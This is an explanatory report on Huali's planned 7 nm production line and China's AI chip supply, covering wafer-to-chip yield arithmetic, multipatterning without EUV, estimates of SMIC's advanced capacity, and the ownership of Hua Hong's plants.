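# Hua Hong's planned 7 nm output and China's supply of AI chips

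## The terms and companies behind the wafer figures

Hua Hong Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, is China's second-largest chipmaker. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Huali, the part of the group that makes chips for other companies, was preparing a 7 nm production line and planned a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year (carried in Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). Chips of this type can run artificial intelligence models, and SMIC was the only other company in China that could make them at the time.

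To estimate the supply of AI chips, a wafer figure has to be converted into a number of chips. This takes several steps, and each one wastes some silicon. The figure also describes what a plant should be able to make by a certain date, rather than what it has made.

### From wafer to AI chip

A wafer is a disc of silicon, here 300 mm across, on which a plant makes many copies of one circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. Huali and SMIC are foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. A designer first sends the foundry a finished design for a prototype, a step called tape-out, and normally orders in volume only once the prototype works.

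The foundry builds the circuit in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film and etches that pattern into the material underneath. It repeats this dozens of times. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes cutting open the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei, and finding fourteen levels of wiring above the transistors. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced pattern on any layer can ruin a die, and a botched step can ruin the whole wafer.

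Testing usually comes next, while the dies are still on the wafer. Probes touch each die to check whether it works, and the share that works is the yield. AI chips have lower yields than phone chips because their dies are bigger. Defects occur more or less at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. For illustration, if a process left one fatal defect in every five square centimetres, or about 140 on a wafer, about 76% of dies the size of the Kirin 9030 (around 140 mm²) would have no fatal defects. That share would drop to 45% at 400 mm² and 26% at 665 mm².

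The two larger sizes are those of real chips. Epoch AI, a research group, gives roughly 665 mm² for each of the two logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and roughly 400 mm² for each of the two in its successor, the Ascend 950. Many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the foundry business, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei shrank the dies to get an acceptable yield from a less mature process. Designers can also rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part and selling a slower chip, so two yield figures for the same line may differ in whether they include rescued dies.

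Cutting a wafer into dies wastes less of it. Dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so the dies at the rim are incomplete. A standard formula gives the number of whole dies.

The logic dies then go to a packaging plant, which mounts them on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. A single logic die can't be much larger than about 850 mm², so newer AI chips put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell has two, with eight stacks of memory, so a hundred good dies make at most fifty chips. Some packages also fail, and a bad joint wastes all the dies in the package, which have already passed their tests, along with the expensive memory. If the foundry's customer can't get enough HBM, good dies go unused until more arrives.

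### Why "7 nm" is a name

Process names once gave a real dimension on the chip. Hua Hong's listed company, 华虹半导体, still defines the process node as the width of a line in the glossary of its acquisition report, *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易报告书摘要（修订稿）* (2026). At 7 nm, the name no longer matches a physical dimension. Ahmad and Wagner measured SMIC's newest 7 nm process, which SMIC calls N+3, and found gates 57 nm apart and the tightest wires 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre. The fins, thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, are about 32 nm apart and have a calculated thickness of a little over 5 nm.

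A process's nanometre name roughly tracks its transistor density. SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and TSMC's N6, from the same 7 nm family, fits 108 million. TSMC's N3P, the 3 nm process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million according to Epoch AI, twice the density of N+3. Density also varies among processes called 7 nm. By Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, a basic N+3 cell takes up about 18% less area than the equivalent in N+2, SMIC's previous version, which is also called 7 nm.

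TSMC has since moved on to 2 nm, which heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* counts as three full generations ahead. 7 nm chips are still in demand mostly because Chinese designers have trouble getting anything better. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI processors, lost access to TSMC shortly after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2023.

AI work divides well across many processors, so a designer with weaker chips can use more of them, by putting more dies in each package or more packages in each system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips into one high-speed system, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72 processors. The gap per chip is still wide. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950DT, made on N+3, at about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. But the 950DT is a working AI chip, and buyers of AI chips will accept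 a production cost that would be too high for a phone processor, a point heise makes about Huali's line in particular.

### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV machines

Lithography machines project the patterns onto the wafer, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese foundries use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm, in "immersion" machines that hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. China's own lithography machines can handle processes down to about 28 nm, according to heise, so Huali may well be using older ASML machines. Reuters could not establish whose equipment is on the production line.

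A single DUV exposure can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart. Tighter spacing takes several passes, called multipatterning. In the variant that fits Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of N+3, the foundry prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines. This leaves two thin walls where each line stood, which halves the spacing. Repeating the process with the walls halves it again. The fins on N+3 are 32 nm apart, consistent with printing lines 128 nm apart and halving the spacing twice. One of the wiring layers has a spacing of 40 nm, about the limit for one halving, and the tightest wires, at 32.5 nm, need two.

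TSMC also made its first generation of 7 nm chips without EUV. But the extra passes in multipatterning need extra masks (the stencils that hold the patterns) and more machine time, so production costs more and the same machines process fewer wafers.

It also creates more chances for defects. Each pass has to line up with the ones before it, and heise reports that export rules stop ASML from selling China machines that align to better than 1.5 nm, while the best machines now align to less than 1 nm. The tightest wires on N+3 are only 21.5 to 24 nm wide, so a 1.5 nm error matters. SMIC has been shipping 7 nm chips since 2022, but analysts still described its yields as weak in the Reuters report that Dawn printed.

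All these measurements come from SMIC's chips, but they are probably a fair guide to Huali's, because Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Huali.

### Capacity and output

The "few thousand wafers a month" is planned capacity, the number of wafers Huali intends the line to be able to start each month. Installed capacity is the number the machines already in place can handle, and wafers started is the number the plant begins processing. Good dies and finished chips are what remain after the losses described above. Plans for a new plant also tend to span years. When Huali broke ground on what is now Fab 6, where it is developing the 7 nm process, it expected the plant to open in 2018 with 10,000 wafers a month and to reach about 40,000 only by 2022, according to SHINE's *Huali’s plant to make advanced chips*.

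At an established foundry, capacity and output are nearly equal, which may be why people treat them as one number. Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor's *二零二六年第三季度业绩公布* (2026), the quarterly results of the group's listed arm, gives a capacity of 636,000 wafers a month. That is 1.908 million over three months, and the company shipped 1.911 million. It reported 102.9% utilisation, so a busy plant can slightly exceed its rated capacity. The company counts in 8-inch equivalents, so its figures can't be compared directly with Huali's, which refers to 300 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so 636,000 comes to about 283,000 300 mm wafers.

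Multiplying a new line's latest monthly rate by 12 can overstate its output for the year. If Huali started 500 wafers in July 2026 and raised the monthly number by 500 until it reached 3,000 in December, it would have started 10,500 wafers in 2026, not the 36,000 that December's rate would give over a full year. Wafers also take time to get through a plant. If that time is three months, which is plausible for a process with this many steps, only the 3,000 wafers started from July to September would be finished by the end of the year. Some of those would be test production, wafers that a foundry runs to develop and check its process before it sells chips in volume.

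heise puts TSMC at around 1.3 million wafers a month across all its processes, old and new. Three thousand a month is less than 0.25% of that.

### The companies

Hua Hong Group belongs to the city of Shanghai and has seven plants. Huali runs two of them, Fab 5 and Fab 6. Fab 5 makes chips at 40 nm and above. Fab 6, the group's most advanced plant, makes 22 nm and 28 nm chips and has been the site of the 7 nm work since 2025.

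The companies' names are easy to confuse. Chen's *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the group's listed arm, Hua Hong Grace (called Hua Hong Semiconductor until May), finished buying 97.5% of Shanghai Huali Microelectronics, or Huali Micro. The listed company almost certainly doesn't own the 7 nm line, though. Huali Micro went through a corporate division in August 2025, according to Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Hua Hong Grace bought Fab 5, which has a capacity of 38,000 wafers a month at 65/55 nm and 40 nm, according to the figures in the deal report from 华虹半导体. The same report lists Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing as a separate company.

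Hua Hong Grace's third-quarter results also suggest that the company doesn't include Fab 6. They list six working plants after the purchase, one fewer than the group's seven. So investors probably won't find the 7 nm line in Hua Hong Grace's accounts.

SMIC is China's largest foundry and the third-largest in the world. Its revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2025, compared with $4.5 billion for Hua Hong. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

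Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, designs its own processors, including the Ascend AI chips, through an arm called HiSilicon. SMIC makes many of these processors. Three of Reuters's sources said that Huawei had also worked with Huali on the 7 nm technology. Huawei reportedly operates its own chip plants too, so it may end up competing with Huali.

The Reuters report in Dawn names only one designer using the new line, Biren, and cites a single source for the claim. Biren was using the line for tape-out, which commits a designer to a prototype but not to volume production.

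## SMIC's advanced capacity up to February 2026

SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm class wafer capacity. Outside estimates for the end of 2025 and the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 50,000, so the few thousand that Huali plans could be a sizeable addition to China's supply or a fairly small one. Estimates of SMIC's yield on AI chips also vary, by a factor of two.

### Three versions of 7 nm

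SMIC first produced 7 nm chips in July 2021 at its SN2 plant in Shanghai, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS. That was more than a year before the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. SMIC called this first version of its 7 nm process N+1, and analysts abroad reported the chips in 2022.

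Huawei, once one of TSMC's largest customers, became SMIC's most important customer after American export rules cut it off from TSMC in late 2020. It later switched its flagship phones to Qualcomm chips that worked only on 4G networks. In August 2023 it released a 5G phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor of its own design, the Kirin 9000S. SMIC made the processor on N+2, its second version of 7 nm, and Huawei's next two phone processors also used N+2. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a claim that N+2 closely copies TSMC's N7.

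SMIC's N+3 process appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. SMIC had said nothing about the process, and observers had guessed that it was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, measured the structures on the die and found that N+3 is a denser version of SMIC's existing 7 nm process (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

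Ahmad and Wagner later measured an 18% cut in cell area from N+2 to N+3. If this accounts for the whole gain in density, N+2 has about 93 million transistors per square millimetre, against 113 million for N+3. They think a future N+4 could reach about 138 million, which they equate with TSMC's N5. N+3 is therefore roughly halfway between N+2 and the 5 nm process that TSMC was already using to make Huawei's chips in 2020. When banks and newspapers write about 5 nm production at SMIC, they almost certainly mean N+3.

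SMIC's process is also worse than its density suggests. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W than the Kirin 9030's fastest core does on 4.5 W. They attribute this partly to Huawei's core design and partly to the process, since Apple's chips are made on much newer TSMC lines.

### Estimates of capacity

CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's 7 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month and its target at 50,000 by the end of 2025. They said that by December 2024 SMIC had enough immersion lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across SN2 and SN1, a sister plant that makes 14 nm chips, but was held back by a shortage of American machines for etching, depositing films and inspecting wafers. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such machines legally and weren't using all of them, and Huawei had more at its plant in Dongguan.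 According to the sources, Huawei arranged for SMIC to get them, and by early 2025 they were running at SN2 or waiting there for installation. Floor space then became the limit. SMIC had planned to split the 85,000 wafers evenly between the two plants, which would leave about 42,500 for SN2, and CSIS couldn't tell where SMIC would make the rest of the 50,000.

Two forecasts made later in 2025 were close to that target. In June, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year, with expansion in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing (The National, 2025). In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast 45,000 for the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It describes these numbers as conservative. The figures cover SMIC's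 processes at 7 nm and below and exclude the plants Huawei is building for itself.

In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cited two people who put China's total output of "relatively advanced" chips at less than 20,000 wafers.

Other banks have counted different things. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relies on a snippet posted on social media, reports that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to produce 7,000 wafers a month in 2025 primarily for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes UBS as saying that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced plants could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware treats these figures as totals, but "expansion" could also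 mean the capacity added each year. UBS says China is aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Capacity would rise to that level fairly steadily if the figures are yearly additions, but it would have to grow by about 100,000 in 2027 alone if they are totals.

| Source and date | Wafers a month | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 20,000; target of 50,000 by end of 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm production | Industry sources |
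| Jefferies in The National, June 2025 | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC's advanced capacity | Bank forecast |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | Research firm's forecast |
| Morgan Stanley in Wccftech, 2025 | 7,000 in 2025 | SMIC wafers, mainly for Ascend chips | Bank forecast, third-hand |
| UBS in Tom's Hardware, early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Several "advanced" plants; totals or additions | Bank's industry discussions |
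| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | Under 20,000 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | Two unnamed people |

Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. A wafer yields about 16 fully working Ascend dies by CSIS's figures, and each 910C needs two, so 200,000 910Cs would take about 25,000 wafers, or 2,100 a month, before any packaging losses. Kessler's figure is of little use for estimating SMIC's total advanced capacity, because most of its advanced wafers carry other products. Patel and colleagues consider the figure far too low even for Ascend chips.

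### Why the estimates disagree

The figures near 50,000 are all targets or forecasts made before the end of 2025. They agree, but perhaps only because several analysts had heard SMIC's target. The two figures near 20,000 describe production at the time they were reported, nearly a year apart. If both are right, SMIC barely expanded in 2025, despite the machines it got from SiEn, Pensun and Huawei. Nikkei's sources may instead have been repeating an old number.

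Some of the gap could be the difference between capacity and output. That difference is usually small at a busy foundry, and TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, described rising utilisation at both SMIC and Hua Hong in November 2025, so idle production lines can't account for a gap of 25,000 wafers a month. Machines that aren't yet part of a working line might explain it. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment early, might not yet have the supporting equipment, and so "may not be able to form production lines this year". An analyst who tracks machine purchases could count that equipment as capacity long before it processes a wafer. Zhao didn't say which processes the equipment was for.

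Sources also differ on which chips count as advanced. CSIS's figure of 85,000 includes 14 nm wafers. Tom's Hardware interprets UBS's numbers as covering everything at 28 nm and below, though the passage it quotes describes them only as "advanced". If that interpretation is right, the 7 nm share would be much smaller. Nikkei Asia says chips at 10 nm and below are generally considered advanced.

Nikkei's figure for the whole country is less than half the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate for SMIC alone. Counting Huawei's plants, which Patel and colleagues leave out, would widen the gap.

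Without a breakdown of SMIC's capacity by process, outsiders can't tell whether the company was starting 20,000 advanced wafers a month in February 2026 or 45,000. An SMIC executive told Nikkei that the company doesn't explicitly describe any of its plants as advanced. The lower number has slightly better support as an estimate of SMIC's output in 2025, since it comes from people describing production. The higher one is better treated as what SMIC might manage once its equipment is complete. Any comparison with Huali's line should include both numbers.

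### Yields

None of the published yield figures for these processes comes from SMIC. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. The next month, CSIS's sources said this was wrong and the yield was still 20%, with roughly 16 of the about 80 Ascend 910B dies on a wafer fully functional. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's two unnamed sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance, which Huawei's customers don't much want.

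A rough calculation supports CSIS's estimate. CSIS puts the yield on SMIC's phone processors at 50% to 70%. If defects fall at random, a production line with a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone die should have a yield of about 18% on a 665 mm² Ascend die. A 40% Ascend yield would require a phone yield of about 83%. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies free of defects, so the calculation isn't proof. But a 20% Ascend yield is consistent with a 70% phone yield, and the 40% figure is more plausible if it includes partly working dies.

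Morgan Stanley expected the AI chip yield to be 30% at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech, which again relied on the social media snippet. Large dies are difficult for every manufacturer at first. CSIS gives a defect-free yield of about 41.5% for Nvidia's chips when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, while Apple's much smaller A12 phone processor had a yield of over 90% around the same time.

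There is less evidence about N+3's yield, because a teardown examines a chip that has already passed its tests and so can't measure yield. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges" because of the very tight wiring. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data-centre AI chips because yields on such large dies would be too low.

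Huawei was already using N+3 for AI chips. Nikkei Asia reports that the latest Ascend chips use the process, and Epoch AI says the first version of the Ascend 950 was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Smaller dies probably made this possible. At the defect rate that gives a 70% yield on a phone chip, a 400 mm² die like the 950's would yield about 35%, twice as much as the older 665 mm² die. N+3 may well have a higher defect rate. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) acknowledged that smaller dies and advanced packaging could bring yields to a reasonable level.

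### Phone chips and AI chips on the same lines

SMIC makes phone processors and AI chips on the same processes, so the two compete for wafers. A wafer holds about 450 dies the size of a Kirin, which at a 70% yield gives about 315 working phone processors. A wafer used for Ascend 910B dies instead gives 16 good ones at a 20% yield, enough for eight 910Cs. CSIS's sources say about a quarter of those fail in packaging, which leaves six.

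Patel and colleagues report that a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies in 2025, because phone processors made more business sense at those yields. They think Huawei could quickly shift capacity from phone processors to Ascend dies. Other Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still get processors from TSMC, so China wouldn't run out of phones if Huawei made fewer. But Huawei would give up sales in a phone business it had only recently rebuilt.

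They mistakenly write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That many wafers hold only 1.6 million such dies, including the bad ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* restates the claim as several million chips a year, which is at least possible.

Phone sales also give a rough check on the capacity estimates. Epoch AI says Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions. If 30 million a year have a 7 nm class Kirin, they would need 8,000 to 11,000 wafers a month at yields of 50% to 70%. Adding Morgan Stanley's 7,000 for AI chips gives a total of 15,000 to 18,000. The true figure for 2025 was probably higher, because SMIC also makes Huawei's chips for laptops and telecoms equipment, as well as other companies' AI chips. Still, capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month could have supported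 most of what Huawei was selling, and this calculation does not require 45,000.

Two people told Nikkei that central and local governments help decide how SMIC divides this capacity among chip designers. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and several smaller designers. CSIS's sources say that Huawei also has enough influence over SMIC to limit what its rivals receive. Cambricon reportedly planned to more than triple its AI chip output in 2026, but TrendForce (2025) warned that competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit the increase.

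### The dies Huawei got from TSMC

Huawei's AI chip sales in 2024 and 2025 made SMIC look more productive than it was, because TSMC in Taiwan made many of the dies. Huawei ordered them through front companies, in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI names one of these companies, Sophgo, and estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through it in 2024.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies this way. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire gives a figure of nearly three million over 2023 and 2024. To replace 2.9 million good dies at a 20% yield, SMIC would have needed about 180,000 wafers, or 15,000 a month for a year. At a 40% yield, it would have needed half as many. By the lower capacity estimates,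 that is a large part of what SMIC could make.

SMIC may have contributed very little to the Ascend chips of those years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. That comes to about 2 million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed. The TSMC stockpile could have covered nearly all of them. McGuire also suggests this, noting that the Ascend 950, which Huawei planned to release in 2026, has less rated processing power than the 910C. Huawei would have been less likely to take that step back if SMIC had been making 910C dies in large numbers. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C.

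Patel and colleagues disagree, saying that SMIC began producing Ascend dies in volume in the third quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that they projected Huawei could build as many as 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of 2025. That would take 12,500 wafers a month at a 40% yield, or 25,000 at a 20% yield, which is more than SMIC's entire 7 nm output by CSIS's count.

The stockpile of TSMC dies also makes Huawei's production plans a poor guide to SMIC's capacity. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by IEEE ComSoc, that Huawei's projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies it already had in inventory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. The stockpile of foreign HBM used to turn them into finished chips was also running down.

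Since January 2025, American rules have allowed foundries to make advanced chips only for approved designers, which should stop Huawei from placing such orders again. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still getting some server and networking processors from TSMC through other companies later in 2025. If so, SMIC had more capacity left for AI chips.

### The target of 100,000 wafers

Two of Nikkei's sources said China wants to raise its output of advanced chips from less than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 in one to two years. One of them said China wants to add another 500,000 by 2030.

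Nikkei Asia's article doesn't specify whether these figures are monthly. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) also gives no period, while Tom's Hardware and The Asia Business Daily's *China Seeks to Expand Advanced Chip Production Fivefold* give them as monthly. They are almost certainly monthly, because with 20,000 wafers a year SMIC could make only about 6 million phone processors, far too few for Huawei's phone sales, even if it left no wafers for AI chips.

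The first target requires a fivefold increase if the starting point is under 20,000 wafers a month, but only a little more than a doubling if it is SemiAnalysis's 45,000. SMIC expected to add about 40,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026 across all its processes. If the country started from 20,000, SMIC would have to devote two years of growth at that rate entirely to advanced chips, unless other companies built a good part of the capacity.

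The 2030 target is much less plausible. Tom's Hardware's headline gives it as half a million wafers a month in total, but Nikkei Asia's source spoke of adding 500,000, which would bring the total to around 600,000. That is almost half of what TSMC makes across all its processes. The only source for the target is one unnamed person, and Nikkei Asia says it is unclear whether China can expand that far without better access to foreign equipment. An executive at one of SMIC's foreign equipment suppliers told the newspaper that even expanding quickly would be hard.

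SMIC is leading the effort. Liang Mong-Song, one of its co-chief executives, has been helping its Beijing plants copy what the company does in Shanghai. Several Huawei-linked companies in southern China are also preparing to make chips, though Nikkei describes their work as early-stage. PengXinWei is a base for Huawei's chip research and has pilot lines for test production. Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. JHICC, a former memory chipmaker on the US trade blacklist, is letting Chinese equipment and materials companies test their products on a working line.

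Patel and colleagues cited reporting in 2025 that plants they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. That looks very unlikely given Nikkei's description of pilot lines and plans.

Hua Hong has far more manufacturing experience than these newer companies. Three people told Nikkei that Hua Hong had joined the push for advanced chips because central and local governments wanted more domestic production, and one said Huawei was giving it technical support. Nikkei names the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, although the 7 nm work was at Huali's Fab 6. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC's licensing deal with Huali was also the government's decision, not SMIC's.

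## The March 2026 report on Huali's 7 nm line

Reuters published its report on 16 March 2026 and said it was the first to report Huali's 7 nm work. Its sources were at least five people who declined to be named because the information wasn't meant to be public. Reuters doesn't say whether they work for Huali, a supplier, a customer or the government. The version in Dawn gives the number of people behind each claim, and some claims are much better supported than others.

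| Claim | People behind it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Huali is preparing a 7 nm process at its Shanghai plant | Four | How it got the process and how well the process works |
| Huawei has worked with Huali on the technology | Three | What Huawei contributed |
| Huali plans an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two | The exact number, and how much more |
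| Biren is using the line for tape-out | One | Which chip, and when it could go on sale |
| Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier, supported the research | One, separate from the others | Which machines, and whether they are on the line |

Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had developed the process, how efficiently it could make chips or who the main equipment suppliers were. Of these, efficiency matters most for the supply of AI chips because it includes the yield.

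Hua Hong Group and its listed arm did not respond to Reuters, nor did Huali, Huawei, Biren or SiCarrier. ASML said that it doesn't comment on questions about deliveries. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against the report, because a Chinese foundry that confirmed a 7 nm line would risk new American restrictions. The companies would probably have kept quiet even if every detail was right.

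The claim that Huali is working on 7 nm is fairly well supported. Nikkei Asia's sources had described Hua Hong's advanced work a month earlier, but some of them may also have spoken to Reuters, so the two reports may not be independent. Ahmad and Wagner's later account of a licence from SMIC is more useful because it would explain how Huali got the technology. In March, heise had already called it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process.

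The capacity figure has less support because it comes from only two people, and it is vague. "A few thousand" could mean 2,000 wafers a month or 5,000, so any estimate of chip output would vary by a factor of two and a half. Reuters gives no number or date for the later expansion.

Much of the later coverage repeats this one report and so relies on the same five sources, sometimes in firmer language. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* cites only Reuters, whose sources said that Huali was still preparing the process. It also presents Biren's use of the line as fact, without mentioning that only one person had described it. heise's headline reports that Hua Hong is starting 7 nm production, but the article forecasts only small-scale output in 2026.

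### Prototypes and volume production

In Dawn's version, the second half of the report has the heading "Test production underway". The text below it describes research at Fab 6 since 2025, the capacity plan and Biren's tape-out, but doesn't mention test production. The heading is still fair, since a foundry can't develop a process or make a prototype without running wafers. But test production can mean very few wafers, and Reuters doesn't say how many Huali had run by March.

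A tape-out doesn't need many wafers either. Foundries often put prototypes from several customers on the same wafer to share the cost of the masks, so Biren's design may have taken up only part of a small batch. The tape-out does show that Huali's process had become stable enough for a customer to design for. Chip designers work from a process design kit, a set of rules and models from the foundry that describes what its process can make. In its May 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, the listed company 华虹半导体 (now called Hua Hong Grace) explains that a customer's design is tied to the process it was drawn for. Biren therefore can't simply send Huali a design that it prepared for TSMC. If Huali is using SMIC's process, though, a design drawn for SMIC might need much less work.

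Even a successful tape-out in March would have left little time for volume production in 2026. The same reply gives a production time of two to three months for Huali Micro's main products, which are 40 nm and older. A 7 nm chip takes more steps, so three months is probably the minimum. On that basis, Biren could have had prototypes in June at the earliest. If it then tested them for two or three months and placed a volume order straight away, the first finished wafers would have arrived around the end of the year. A design mistake would have added another round of production and testing.

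Huali could still meet its target in that case, because the target is for capacity. It could have enough working machines in December without having shipped any AI chips.

Biren has good reason to try an unproven line. It has no plants of its own, it lost access to TSMC because of the 2023 blacklisting, and the American rules of January 2025 make it hard to find a replacement abroad. SMIC is the only alternative in China, and it gives priority to Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit.

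A second foundry should improve Biren's position, but perhaps not by much. Huawei reportedly helped Huali with the process and may expect wafers in return. Reuters doesn't report how Huali plans to divide the line's output among its customers.

### From 22 nm to 7 nm

Fab 6 makes 28 nm and 22 nm logic chips, according to the company's website, which Reuters cites. A 7 nm line of 3,000 wafers a month would equal only 7.5% of the 40,000 that Huali once planned for the plant, but each 7 nm wafer needs far more machine time than a 28 nm one.

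The two existing processes are similar, since a foundry's 22 nm process is usually a slightly shrunk version of its 28 nm one. Both normally use flat transistors, in which the current runs along the surface of the silicon. The closest wires at 28 nm are typically about 90 nm apart, which a DUV machine can print in one exposure. At 7 nm, the foundry has to build the transistors as fins and put the closest wires 40 nm apart or less, which requires multipatterning.

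Two generations come between them, one at 16 or 14 nm and one at 10 nm. The large foundries used these to learn the new techniques in stages, first fins and then more multipatterning. SMIC had a 14 nm process before its 7 nm one. The website, as Reuters describes it, doesn't list either generation among Fab 6's current products.

In its reply to the exchange, Hua Hong Semiconductor argues that even moving from 40 nm to anything smaller requires simultaneous advances in lithography, etching and film deposition. It also says that a company decides which processes a plant will run when it first invests in the plant, and that an advanced line needs different technology, machines and funding. The company was trying to convince the exchange that the group's plants don't compete with each other, so it had a reason to stress the differences. But the technical point is sound, and it suggests that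 the 7 nm line is largely a new production line inside an existing building. Huali may be able to reuse some lithography machines, because plants that make 28 nm chips already need immersion machines for their finest layers. Each machine moved to 7 nm would reduce Fab 6's capacity for 28 nm and 22 nm chips.

Research began in 2025, and the capacity is due by the end of 2026, less than two years later. Developing a 7 nm process from scratch in that time seems very unlikely, but meeting the schedule is at least possible with a licence for a process that SMIC has been running for years and help from Huawei engineers.

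Huali has started from someone else's process before. When Huali Micro began in 2010, it licensed a basic 65 nm process from IMEC, a Belgian research centre, and used it to develop its own 55 nm and 40 nm versions. Its first 55 nm image sensor for phones came in 2013, and volume production followed in 2014, about four years after the licence. Huali Micro was a new company then, and SMIC's processes are closer to finished than IMEC's was because they already run in a commercial plant. But they are much harder to run, and a process copied into a new plant usually starts with a lower yield than it had in the old one.

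### Who owns Fab 6

As background to the 7 nm work, Reuters reported that it followed a December 2025 announcement by the group's listed arm, which said it would buy a controlling stake in Huali Micro and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.10 billion) for technological upgrades and research there. The filings almost completely contradict the impression this could easily give, that investors in the listed company were paying for the 7 nm line.

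Reuters uses "Huali Microelectronics" for the whole business that runs Fab 5 and Fab 6, which was roughly correct only until 2025. According to 华虹半导体, Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, now a separate company, was a subsidiary of Huali Micro until the corporate division of August 2025. On 29 August, Hua Hong Semiconductor signed the agreement to buy what was left of Huali Micro, according to its *Major and Connected Transaction* (2025). The December announcement that Reuters mentions added the price and the details.

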